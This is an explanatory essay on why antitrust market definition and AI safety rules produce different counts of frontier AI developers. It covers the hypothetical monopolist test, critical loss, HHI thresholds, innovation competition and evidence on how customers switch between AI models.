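# Why antitrust markets and safety rules count frontier AI developers differently

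## Why two fields of law count AI developers

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, and the newer law of AI safety both depend on knowing which companies build advanced artificial intelligence. Competition authorities need a list of these companies to judge a merger, an investment or a complaint that a large company is shutting out its rivals. Safety regulators need one to decide who must publish safety plans and report accidents. Both fields cover the same industry, and often the same few companies, but their lists can differ considerably in length.

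Both lists start from the foundation model, an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or others can adapt to many tasks. *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, a press release from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), contains much the same definition. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. A company that only sells or hosts somebody else's frontier model is not a frontier developer. This exclusion matters a great deal because of how models get from developers to customers.

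### From training to sale

To make a foundation model, a developer first pretrains it by running an enormous quantity of text, images or other material through a program that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model will produce. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), equivalent to roughly 112 million novels according to the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The next stage is fine-tuning. In one common method, people rank the model's answers, and the developer uses the rankings to push the model towards the answers people prefer. Running the finished model to answer a user's request is called inference.

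A model's training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make it, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Training compute is expensive. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the cost of training a leading model at close to $1 billion and expected it to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One cloud company wrote in a document it gave to the FTC that the quality of results depended mostly on how much computing power a developer could use for training. Many developers therefore rent computers from a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design their own AI chips, and at the time of the FTC study, outside developers could use those chips only by renting them through the designer's cloud.

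A developer can make a finished model available in several ways. It may offer the model in an app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or build it into an existing product, as Google has done with its office software. It may also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive answers. A closed model is available only in these ways, while an open-weight model's weights are published, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it.

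Cloud companies add another route by hosting models they did not train. The CMA thought this important enough to show "AI release" as a separate layer of the industry in the UK government's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), which listed what each platform then offered. Amazon's Bedrock offered Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 2 and models from several smaller developers alongside Amazon's own. Google's Vertex AI offered more than 130 models, including Claude 3 and Llama 2. Microsoft's Azure had exclusive third-party access to OpenAI's models.

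Suppose a law firm bought a drafting tool from a software company in the spring of 2024, and the tool sent every request to Claude 3 on Bedrock. The software company was the seller, Amazon was the host and Anthropic was the developer. If the law firm had then switched to a rival tool that also ran on Claude 3, the software company would have lost a customer and Anthropic would have lost nothing. Sellers can therefore compete fiercely even when developers compete very little. Similarly, Amazon, Google and IBM all offered Llama 2, so a customer could choose among three hosts and still get the same developer's model.

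Ownership also makes developers harder to count. By January 2025, according to public reports that the FTC staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The deals gave the investors significant equity and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, and they committed the developers to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud. All three investors also develop their own AI models. Google, for example, trained its Gemini models while holding a stake in Anthropic and hosting Anthropic's Claude. To decide whether Google and Anthropic are fully separate competitors, a competition authority would want to know how far Google can influence what Anthropic does. A safety regulator is more likely to count them as two, since both organisations know how to train such a model and each has its own managers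 who decide what to do with it.

Even "a model" is an ambiguous unit to count. The CMA reported more than 330 known foundation models worldwide in April 2024. At the time, Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, held over 500,000 model versions, most of them presumably adaptations of other models. For example, Microsoft's Orca-Math, a small model for mathematics, is a fine-tuned version of a model from the French developer Mistral. Orca-Math would add one to a count of products, but not to a count of organisations able to train a foundation model from scratch.

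### What competition authorities are looking for

The basic concern of competition law is market power, a seller's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. A seller lacks this power when its customers have good alternatives. Authorities therefore try to identify the alternatives, and they call the resulting set of products and places the relevant market.

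The CMA says it fears that a few technology companies that already dominate other digital markets will shape the AI market too, leaving businesses and consumers with less choice, lower quality and higher prices. Vestager, Cardell and colleagues' *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, issued in July 2024 by the heads of the European, British and American authorities, describes how this might happen. Companies that control chips, computing power, data or expertise might withhold them from rivals. Companies with power in existing markets might use their control of distribution to extend it into AI. And a large company might use a partnership to keep a newcomer from threatening its position.

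In this field, concentration usually means that a few sellers account for most of the sales in a relevant market. It can also mean control of an input, as when Vestager and colleagues warn of "concentrated control of key inputs". Control of inputs is easier to measure at present. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites estimates that Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in 2023 and that three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. The OECD found market shares for foundation models difficult to obtain.

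Concentration is a warning sign but does not prove harm. The OECD's economists call the business of developing models "highly oligopolistic", meaning dominated by a few large sellers, but they also describe leadership as highly contested. They cite evidence that a model seldom stays among the best offers for its price for more than a few months, and that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. This is decent but not conclusive evidence of rivalry. Prices can fall because the technology gets cheaper, regardless of who sells it, and the OECD adds that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use so many more tokens that the bill for a job may still rise. The economists care mostly about whether newcomers will still be able to challenge the leaders some years from now.

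### What safety regulators are looking for

Safety governance, by contrast, is concerned with who can build a system capable of large-scale harm and whether a regulator can reach all of them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, traces the policy use of "frontier" to a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, who applied it to highly capable foundation models that might pose "severe risks to public safety". Developers now test for such risks before release by checking whether a model gives real help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether it can act on its own beyond human control.

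Market share has little to do with which developers a safety regulator needs to watch. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, a developer with 1 percent of sales needs watching as much as one with 50 percent. The developer may not be selling its model at all. Sexton reports that in the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their latest models to selected companies and organisations because the models were so good at attacking and defending computer systems. Such models would barely register in sales figures, even though they were exactly the ones a safety regulator would want to know about.

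According to Rijo, the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The model does not have to be on the market, and several developers can be at the frontier at once because a model only has to beat those older ones. Legislators have mostly wanted a definition that is easier to check, so they use a threshold, usually an amount of training compute.

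Concentration in this field means how few organisations can build the most powerful AI systems, and it has no standard index. Having fewer companies to inspect makes a regulator's job easier, but it also leaves a great deal of power with the people who run them. The OECD finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China, so most governments are trying to supervise foreign companies that may be beyond their reach. Open weights make supervision harder still, because an order to a developer doesn't control what people do with a model they have already downloaded.

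### One industry, several counts

As of early December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their best models ranked first, second and third, respectively, in the November ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI first. In the blind user votes reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google holds the first three places, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the seventh.

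The total number of developers is much less clear. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, with 453 active models. Wolters Kluwer's *Frenemies in the GenAI Playground?* (2024), a competition-law blog post, had already reported 310 language models from 94 organisations sixteen months earlier, so the two counts evidently follow different rules about what to include. Sexton, writing for safety policymakers, lists seven frontier models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

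Economists do not always count more developers than safety experts do. The OECD found that only 8 developers had a model on its price-performance frontier, the set of models for which there is no cheaper alternative of the same quality. These need not be the 8 most capable developers, since a cheap and modest model can qualify. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Rijo cites, found that as of June 2025, 12 developers had models above the lower of the compute thresholds now in law.

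None of these figures comes from a relevant market in the legal sense, either. The FTC staff say explicitly that they use "market" in its everyday sense and are not trying to define an antitrust market. A long list of developers shows that many companies make something called a language model, but not that one company's customers would accept another's model instead.

A model can be close to the leader on one reasonable measure and far behind on another. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had a rating of 1,482 in the November user votes, against 1,527 for the leader. Under the standard formula for such ratings, that 45-point gap means users would prefer the leader's answer only about 56 times in 100. But when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on scientific research tasks in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34 percent of them and the best model 63 percent. Moonshot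 therefore looks like a good rival to the leaders for a company that wants a chatbot, but well behind them to an official who worries about who can automate dangerous research.

One simple explanation for the difference between the long and short lists is that they count the same thing and one of them is wrong. The long lists may include weak models that no serious customer would take in place of a leading one, which would make the market as narrow as the frontier. Or the short lists may rest on thresholds that leave out capable developers, which would make the frontier more crowded than safety regulators suppose. Evidence about what customers switch to and what the excluded models can do would reveal either mistake.

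The other simple answer is that the lists measure different things and can both be right. The Kimi figures seem to support this more comfortable view, but it is less satisfying when an official has to act. If two frontier developers wanted to merge, the official would have to allow or forbid a single merger that would change both counts.

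## How competition law draws a market

If two frontier developers did propose to merge, a competition authority would first ask what their customers could buy instead. *Market Definition* (Moresi, Salop and Woodbury, 2017) describes the hypothetical monopolist test as the standard method for answering this in merger cases. The test depends on substitutability, meaning how readily customers would switch from one product to another. The authority asks whether a company that controlled both developers' models could make money by treating customers worse, and it does not have to decide whether the models are alike.

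### The hypothetical monopolist test

The authority begins with a narrow group of products, often a single product of one of the merging companies. It imagines that one company is the only present and future seller of everything in the group, and that this company makes a small but lasting price increase while prices outside the group stay the same. If enough customers would leave to make the increase unprofitable, the group is too narrow, because it omits products that customers regard as good alternatives. The authority then adds the closest alternative and repeats the test until the increase would be profitable. American agencies often use an increase of 5 percent, according to *Market Definition*, a section of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in 2023. The European Commission uses 5 to 10 percent.

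To judge whether a rise would pay, economists often calculate the critical loss, which is the share of sales the seller could lose and still earn the same profit as before:

critical loss = t / (t + m)

Here t is the price rise as a fraction of the old price, and m is the margin, the fraction of the old price that is left after the cost of supplying one more unit. On each unit that used to sell for a dollar, the seller earned m dollars before the rise and earns t + m dollars after it. The seller therefore breaks even if it keeps m / (t + m) of its old sales and loses the rest.

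Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on the computing needed to serve them, a margin of 60 percent. If it sells 1,000 million tokens a day, it earns $6,000. If it raised the price by 5 percent, to $10.50, it would earn $6.50 per million and would need to sell only about 923 million tokens to match that. The critical loss is therefore about 7.7 percent of sales. For a 10 percent rise, it would be about 14.3 percent. The margin excludes the cost of training the model because the developer doesn't get that money back when a customer leaves.

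Now suppose that a single seller of this one model would lose 12 percent of its sales after a 5 percent rise. That is more than 7.7 percent, so the model is not a market by itself. The authority adds the closest rival model, with the same margin, and estimates that a single seller of both would lose 9 percent. It adds a third and the loss falls to 5 percent. The rise now pays, and the three models form a relevant market. (These losses are invented. An authority would have to estimate real ones, for example from records of what customers did when prices changed.)

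The group of three can be a market even though some customers would leave for a fourth model. The American agencies accept that a narrow group can be a market when significant substitutes lie outside it, and that a wider group may be a market too. They can challenge a merger that harms competition in any of these markets. So the test does not always give a single count of competing developers.

At a margin of 90 percent, the critical loss for a 5 percent price rise is only about 5.3 percent. A lawyer defending a merger of two software companies might therefore argue that, with margins so high, even a small loss of customers would make a price rise unprofitable, so the market must be wide. The Department of Justice replies that high margins normally mean customers are not very sensitive to price, so the predicted loss should be smaller too.

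The invented example shows why. A developer with a 60 percent margin that would lose 12 percent of its sales by raising its price 5 percent should probably have been charging less already. If a 5 percent cut brought in 12 percent more sales, its daily profit would rise from $6,000 to $6,160. The price it actually chose implies a loss of roughly t / m, or 8.3 percent, only a little above the critical loss. Suppose this model and a second, similar one would each pick up more than about 8 percent of the sales the other lost. A single seller of both could then profit by raising both prices, and the market could contain two models instead of three.

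This reasoning assumes that developers set prices to maximise their present profit. If a developer instead keeps prices low to gain users, its margin would reveal little about its customers. Scholars also disagree about how well critical loss analysis works in general. Yang (2018), in *A New Solution to Market Definition*, dates the method to 1989 and reports that scholars have long criticised it for finding markets that are too narrow. Yang blames the way people apply the formula, not the formula itself, but thinks that both the formula and the wider test have other problems that nobody can fix.

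It also matters whose price goes up. If a legal drafting tool costs $100 a month and $10 of that pays for a developer's tokens, a 5 percent rise in the token price adds 50 cents, which few lawyers would notice. The software company that buys the tokens is much more likely to, and it may be able to switch to another model without telling the lawyers. American agencies can base the price rise on the merging companies' own contribution to a product. For an oil pipeline, they can use the implied charge for transport instead of the full price of the oil. For the drafting tool, this approach would focus on the software company's choices.

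### Free products and misleading prices

Many people use chatbots for free, and raising a price of zero by 5 percent leaves it at zero. For such products, authorities replace the price rise with a small but lasting fall in quality. According to an article in ProMarket, the American agencies made this explicit in 2023, when they widened the price test to cover any "other worsening of terms". The terms include service, investment in capacity and innovative effort. The European Commission describes a similar test for free products in its 2024 notice on market definition, which replaced a notice from 1997.

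A hypothetical monopolist over chatbots might make users wait longer for answers, or send their questions to a smaller model that costs less to run. The critical loss formula still works if the change saves money. On a $20 subscription that costs $8 to serve, a smaller model that saved $1 would benefit the seller as much as a 5 percent price rise, so the seller would again break even if it lost about 7.7 percent of its subscribers. It is harder to decide how much worse the smaller model can be before the fall in quality stops being "small", because quality has no agreed unit. In its 2022 judgment on Google's Android system, the EU's General Court accepted that the Commission could use the quality test without fixing a precise amount of degradation. This makes the test usable but leaves the authority a good deal of discretion.

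Even an ordinary price can mislead an authority that is defining a market. A monopolist raises its price until a further rise would lose it too many customers. At that point customers will consider quite poor alternatives, so another 5 percent increase would be unprofitable. An authority that starts from the monopoly price will therefore keep adding these alternatives to the market until the monopolist looks like one seller among many.

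In 1956, the US Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont had no monopoly, even though it made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States. The Court placed cellophane in a market with other flexible wrappings, where it had less than 20 percent of sales. Critics replied that customers might have turned to those wrappings only because cellophane already cost so much. Economists call overlooking this possibility the cellophane fallacy.

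When the American agencies ask whether a company is already dominant, they allow for the problem by starting from the terms that would probably prevail in a more competitive market. In an ordinary merger case, they compare the outcome with what would probably happen without the merger. If developers now sell access very cheaply to attract users, the opposite error could occur. Customers getting a bargain will tolerate a small price rise, so the market may look narrower than it will once the bargain ends.

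### Suppliers who can switch and customers who cannot

Suppliers can be substitutes for one another even when their present products are not. In the standard example, a customer who needs glossy paper for an art book won't accept office paper, but a mill may be able to switch quickly from one grade to the other. A supplier that raised the price of glossy paper would then soon face competition from the office-paper mills. Under its 2024 notice, the European Commission can put such products in one market if most of the suppliers could switch quickly and without significant extra cost or risk.

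The Commission might similarly put medical and legal models in the same market if every developer of a large general model could fine-tune it for medical records within weeks, even though no hospital would buy a legal model. This argument would not cover a company that had never trained a large model, because it would first need the computing power and the people. The American agencies define a market by customers' choices alone and consider suppliers' responses later, when they calculate market shares or ask whether newcomers would enter. The agencies could therefore define a narrower market for medical models than the Commission would, even if they agreed on the facts.

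The American agencies may also define a narrow market around a group of customers if the seller can offer them different terms from everyone else and they cannot avoid those terms by buying through somebody who gets a better deal. API access to a model seems to fit the first condition well, since the developer knows each account and can negotiate with it separately. The second depends on whether resellers can offer the same access at a lower price.

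A bank that has rebuilt its software around one model or a government department that can use only approved suppliers might be such a customer. The market may even be a single customer where a seller negotiates each contract separately, although the agencies usually group customers in similar positions. Regulation and language can also narrow a market geographically. If a country's law barred hospitals from sending records to foreign servers, a foreign developer with no servers in that country would be outside those hospitals' market, even if its model was very good.

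The agencies sometimes identify a market without a numerical test. They can rely on direct evidence that the merging companies compete closely, evidence that a company is already using market power, or practical signs such as distinct customers and prices. Any one of these may be enough. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, objected that the draft of the 2023 guidelines gave officials too much freedom. Its *Gerrymandering Redux* compares the result to the merger cases of the 1960s, when, by this account, the government drew markets to suit its case. The danger seems real, although a strict numerical test would be hard to run on free or fast-changing products.

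### Market shares and the HHI

After it has defined a market, the authority can calculate each seller's share and summarise the shares in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one seller's share in percent. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, and ten equal sellers have an HHI of 1,000. Squaring makes large sellers count for more. A merger between sellers with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, so a company with 20 percent that buys one with 10 percent adds 400 points. Shares can be based on sales, but for free products the European Commission may count active users or the time they spend.

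Under their current guidelines, the American agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800. In a market that concentrated, a merger of two sellers with a little over 7 percent each is enough to meet this test. The 2010 guidelines were less strict, with thresholds of 200 points for the increase and 2,500 for the level (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The agencies also presume that a merger is unlawful if the merged company would have more than 30 percent of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100 points. The companies can try to rebut either presumption, and the courts do not have to follow the guidelines.

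These rules have survived a change of government. Wohlleben (2025), in *The Structural Presumption*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump chose to lead the FTC, kept the 2023 guidelines because he valued stability and thought rewriting them would take too much time and money. Nothing seems to have replaced them as of early December 2026.

Europe has changed more. The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on December 7, 2026, for deals that companies notify after January 1, 2027, according to Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026). Germany and France had pushed for changes, and Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) presents the result as a relaxation. The draft from earlier in the year contained "safe harbours", conditions under which the Commission would not normally object. Mondaq's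 *A new playbook for M&A in the EU* lists four of them:

- a combined market share below 25 percent
- a combined share below 50 percent, with an HHI increase below 150
- an HHI below 1,000 after the merger
- an HHI between 1,000 and 2,000 after the merger, with an increase below 250

A merger that raised the HHI by 200 points to 1,900 would have been presumptively unlawful in the United States but inside a safe harbour under the European draft. However, the Commission described its figures as only indicative and reserved the right to find harm below them, especially in markets where innovation matters.

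The choice of market can matter more than the choice of threshold. Koh (2024), in *Market Definition*, tested this on the merger of the American supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway, using 2009 sales data from Washington State. When the market included every kind of grocery store, the post-merger HHI was 1,576, too low for the first American presumption. When it excluded wholesale clubs such as Costco, natural-food stores and limited-assortment stores, the HHI was 2,152, well above the threshold. Excluding the clubs alone was enough to trigger the presumption, but excluding either or both of the other formats was not.

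Koh then repeated the exercise for areas within five miles of each of the merging companies' stores. The presumption applied in 143 areas when the market included all the formats and in 188 when it included only supermarkets and supercentres, although the stores and their sales were the same in both calculations. A competition authority deciding whether open-weight models belong in the same market as closed ones would face the same kind of problem that Koh describes for Costco, and two careful economists might well report different levels of concentration.

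Narrowing a market can also lower its HHI. Koh gives the example of three sellers with sales of 1, 1 and 98. Their HHI is 9,606, but it falls to 5,000 if the analyst excludes the largest seller. A definition that left out a dominant developer, perhaps because it offered its model only inside its own products, could make a concentrated industry look less concentrated.

For now, at least, an American authority that wants to win in court will usually have to define a market. The US Supreme Court said in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) that courts usually need an accurate market definition before they can judge the effects of a company's conduct. Some economists would rather do without market definition. Koh cites Louis Kaplow, who argues that its only purpose is to produce market shares, that shares measure market power badly, and that the reasoning is circular.

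### Competition in research

A laboratory that sells nothing has a market share of zero, even if its rivals invest heavily because they fear what it will produce. To deal with such cases, authorities also look at innovation competition, which is rivalry to develop future products.

The standard case is the European Commission's 2017 decision on the merger of Dow and DuPont, two American chemical companies. Both sold pesticides, and the Commission examined the overlap between their existing products as usual, but it also asked who would discover the next generation of pesticides. It found that only five companies in the world could take a new pesticide from the discovery of an active molecule through testing and registration to sale: Dow, DuPont, BASF, Bayer and Syngenta. Other pesticide companies did little research of their own, or worked in fewer places or on fewer products. The merger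 would have reduced the five to four.

The Commission examined research across the whole industry and within "innovation spaces", narrower areas in which several companies were trying to solve the same problem, such as controlling a particular kind of insect on a particular crop. Some of these spaces had fewer than five serious researchers. The Commission estimated each company's strength from that company's patents and how often later patents cited them. It also relied on internal documents, which indicated that the merged company would spend less on research than the two had spent separately. The Commission approved the merger only after DuPont agreed to sell a large part of its pesticide business, including nearly all of its global pesticide research organisation.

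Among competition authorities' existing tools, this is the closest to a "frontier" market. The Commission counted only the organisations able to produce new pesticides, not everyone who sold them, much as a list of frontier developers leaves out companies that only host or resell a model. It gave more weight to laboratories, staff and a record of discovery than to present sales. But its purpose was to protect farmers from having fewer and worse products to choose from, so it did not need to ask which of the five might make something dangerous.

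The new European guidelines may make this kind of analysis more common. *EU Publishes New Draft Merger Guidelines* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, notes that under the draft the Commission could treat a company with a small market share as an important competitive force because it spent heavily on research, or even because the buyer was willing to pay so much for it. The draft also contained an "innovation shield" for deals that involve a small innovative company. According to another law firm, Ashurst, the shield applies if the companies' businesses do not overlap. If they do, the companies must stay below certain market shares, and enough competition in innovation must remain after the merger. To apply that last condition, officials would have to decide who the remaining innovators are.

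There are serious objections to this approach, starting with the economic ones. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Joseph Schumpeter had argued twenty years earlier that large companies with some market power are best able to pay for research. After Dow/DuPont, the Commission economists Giulio Federico, Gregor Langus and Tommaso Valletti published a model in which a merger between research rivals reduces their effort, since each laboratory's success would take sales from the other. Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo answered in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation* (2018) that the merged company might instead put its effort into one laboratory, avoid duplication and become more likely to succeed.

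In 2001 the drug company Genzyme bought Novazyme, when the two were the only companies developing an enzyme treatment for Pompe disease, a rare and often fatal muscle disorder. The FTC closed its investigation in 2004 without acting. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, argued that neither theory nor evidence justified a presumption that fewer research rivals meant less innovation. Commissioner Mozelle Thompson dissented because the deal had eliminated the only competition to develop the treatment. An HHI for research would have shown a merger to monopoly, but Muris's argument was that nobody knew whether such concentration would reduce innovation.

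Measurement is another difficulty. Research spending doesn't measure results, since a company can spend a great deal and discover nothing. Patents worked fairly well for pesticides, because a new molecule is easy to describe and companies have strong reasons to patent it. They are probably a less useful measure for AI developers, which keep many of their training methods secret. The Commission could also be fairly confident that no sixth company would soon appear, since a new pesticide takes around a decade to develop and register. A new AI model takes much less time. The enormous cost of training a leading model still keeps most companies out, but an authority would need evidence about likely newcomers before it assumed that the group of leading developers would stay the same.

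Reiko Aoki (2026) of the Japan Fair Trade Commission recommends a broader "dashboard" of measures in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, which uses AI as its main example. The dashboard covers market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in companies' positions, switching, and access to important inputs, with weights that vary between technologies and over time. It would capture much that the HHI misses, but a company planning a merger could no longer work out in advance whether the deal would cross the threshold.

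## How far one AI model can replace another

To apply the hypothetical monopolist test to AI models, an authority needs to know how many customers would leave a model if its price rose, and where they would go. Economists published hardly any evidence on this before 2025. There is now a fair amount, but most of it comes from rather unusual groups of customers, and the studies disagree about how willing people are to switch.

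### What happens when a new model launches

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells API access to hundreds of models through one connection. Its customers can switch models easily, and it publishes daily figures for the tokens each model handles. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected these figures for 249 large language models between January 11 and April 11, 2025, and examined how usage changed when developers launched new ones. If customers regard a new model as a replacement for an old one, use of the old one should fall when the new one arrives.

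Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped immediately, but Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 or the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released earlier that month, soon overtook all the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them lost tokens when it arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, didn't visibly displace any other model either, but that launch is a weaker test because Google at first offered the model free and limited how much each customer could use it.

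Many of Claude's customers did not treat Gemini 2.5 Pro as a replacement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though it was cheaper and scored higher on a well-known coding test. Gemini cost $1.25 per million tokens and Claude cost $3. Gemini scored 72.9 percent on the test, and Claude scored 60.4 percent with its extended reasoning switched off. Fradkin suggests that customers may have liked the brand, that Claude may have worked better with their coding tools, or that it may have been better in ways the tests missed.

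Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the work to the end of 2025 and added data from Microsoft's Azure. They found the same pattern for Claude 4 Sonnet, which took its customers mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, xAI launched a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1, which won a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week, helped by subsidies and by coding apps that offered it free. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, stayed on its earlier trend. On Azure, OpenAI's GPT-4o quickly displaced the two most popular models after its release in May 2024. But nearly all the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's, so this was probably another case of a developer replacing its own product.

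This evidence does not establish that each developer has a market more or less to itself. OpenRouter's traffic grew from around 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion in the three months that Fradkin studied. In a market growing that fast, a developer can lose most of its potential new customers to a rival without its own usage falling. This may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Demirer and colleagues noticed that use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one of DeepSeek's models levelled off while Gemini's was rising. A launch may also bring new customers to OpenRouter, or coincide with the arrival of a large app, and the method cannot separate these effects from switching.

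OpenRouter's customers are not typical, either. They are mostly young companies that build apps, and programming and role-play make up a large part of their usage. People who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app are not counted. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter at just under 1 percent of the market for running language models.

Another way to look for substitutes is to check whether customers use several models at once, which economists call multihoming. Fradkin found that four popular apps all used a mix of models, but each of an app's many users may be loyal to one model. The Azure data are better because they track individual companies. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these companies still sent over 90 percent of their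 traffic to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think these companies were mainly experimenting. Even so, a company that has connected to a second model and tried it could presumably switch faster if its main supplier raised prices.

### How customers respond to prices

A launch shows how customers respond when a rival offers a better model, while the market test concerns how they would respond if the model they already use became more expensive. Price rises would be more informative, but developers of closed models rarely change prices after launch. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in only 0.9 percent of weekly observations for closed models, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models.

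They therefore measured how sensitive demand is to price among companies that host the same open-weight model. Because the model is identical, its quality cannot explain why one host is busier than another. In their two best estimates, a host that raised its price by 1 percent lost 1.08 percent and 1.11 percent of its tokens, respectively.

This result describes a choice between two sellers of one model, so it cannot show whether Claude's customers would move to Gemini. Taken literally, it also implies that a host that raised its price by 5 percent would lose a little over 5 percent of its tokens, which is less than the critical loss of 7.7 percent for a seller with a 60 percent margin. If hosts had margins like that, each one would be a market by itself, which is strange when its competitors sell exactly the same thing. The estimated loss is probably this small because the estimates rely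 on day-to-day price differences, and many customers take longer than a day to react. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, so part of the measured response may not involve a human decision.

*State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, reports a much weaker relationship across different models, where a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. It concludes that developers of closed models can charge high prices for important work. That may be true, but better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which alone would make customers look indifferent to price.

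Consumers who pay for chatbots seem much more willing to switch. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, analysed credit and debit card payments by 174 million Americans up to April 2026. They found that, depending on the provider, only 20 to 45 percent of subscribers were still paying it a year later, and that switching increased around major launches. Paying for several services at once was common but became less so as the services improved.

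Egan and colleagues also built a statistical model of what consumers want. Someone who subscribes to both ChatGPT and Claude may find that each makes the other more useful, or may like AI enough to pay for both. By following the same people over time, the researchers could separate the two explanations. They estimate that people have weak preferences for particular providers compared with their general taste for AI, are very sensitive to price, and increasingly see the services as close substitutes. An authority could use findings like these to argue that the leading chatbots belong in one market.

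The card data leave out free users and companies with their own contracts, and Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the main analysis keeps only 82 million of the 174 million consumers. Payment records also cannot show whether someone who cancelled ChatGPT switched to the free version of Gemini or stopped using chatbots, so low retention is weaker evidence of switching than it first appears.

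A study of app-store data, described by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, followed seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and found few signs that the leading ones took users from one another. Big launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category. But people can install a second free app without giving up the first, so download data would probably miss a lot of competition for their time and money.

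The results for programmers and consumers may both be right. A company that has built its software around Claude has to test that software again before switching models, while a consumer can cancel one subscription and start another in a few minutes. If both are right, an authority might find one market for chatbot subscriptions and narrower ones for coding. The dates could also explain part of the difference. Fradkin's data end in April 2025, while the card data run for another year, and Egan and colleagues say the abilities of the leading models continued to converge during that year.

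### When a cheaper model will do

Open-weight models are the hardest case for market definition because they cost so much less. In the OpenRouter data that Nagle and Yue studied, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones 23 cents, according to MIT Sloan. Customers still used closed models for nearly 80 percent of their tokens and spent almost 96 percent of their money on them. Worse performance doesn't fully explain this, since Demirer and colleagues found that open models were almost 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with the same scores on standard tests. They suggest that the tests miss some differences in quality, or that customers worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand.

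Customers have since moved toward open-weight models, which an authority might have left out of the market on those figures alone. Open-weight models had about 25 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026), last updated at the end of August, puts them at 69.1 percent of the tokens attributed to named models. The two calculations may not count quite the same traffic, but a difference in method is unlikely to explain most of such a large change. Anyone who relies on the 2025 studies to exclude open-weight models from a market today would need to explain the increase.

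Open-weight models may also hold down the prices of closed ones without winning many customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a developer cannot charge whatever it likes once customers know they could leave. Its main example is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. It also cites industry reports that DeepSeek set the level of Chinese API prices from early 2025, even for customers who never used it. If this is right, studies of switching understate how much the models compete.

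The price records fit this argument only partly. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Demirer and colleagues found that developers of closed models generally launch a new version at about the old price. Customers got a better model at about the same price, so competition may have forced developers to improve quality instead of cutting prices. But developers might have improved their models anyway to win new kinds of work, and the price records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

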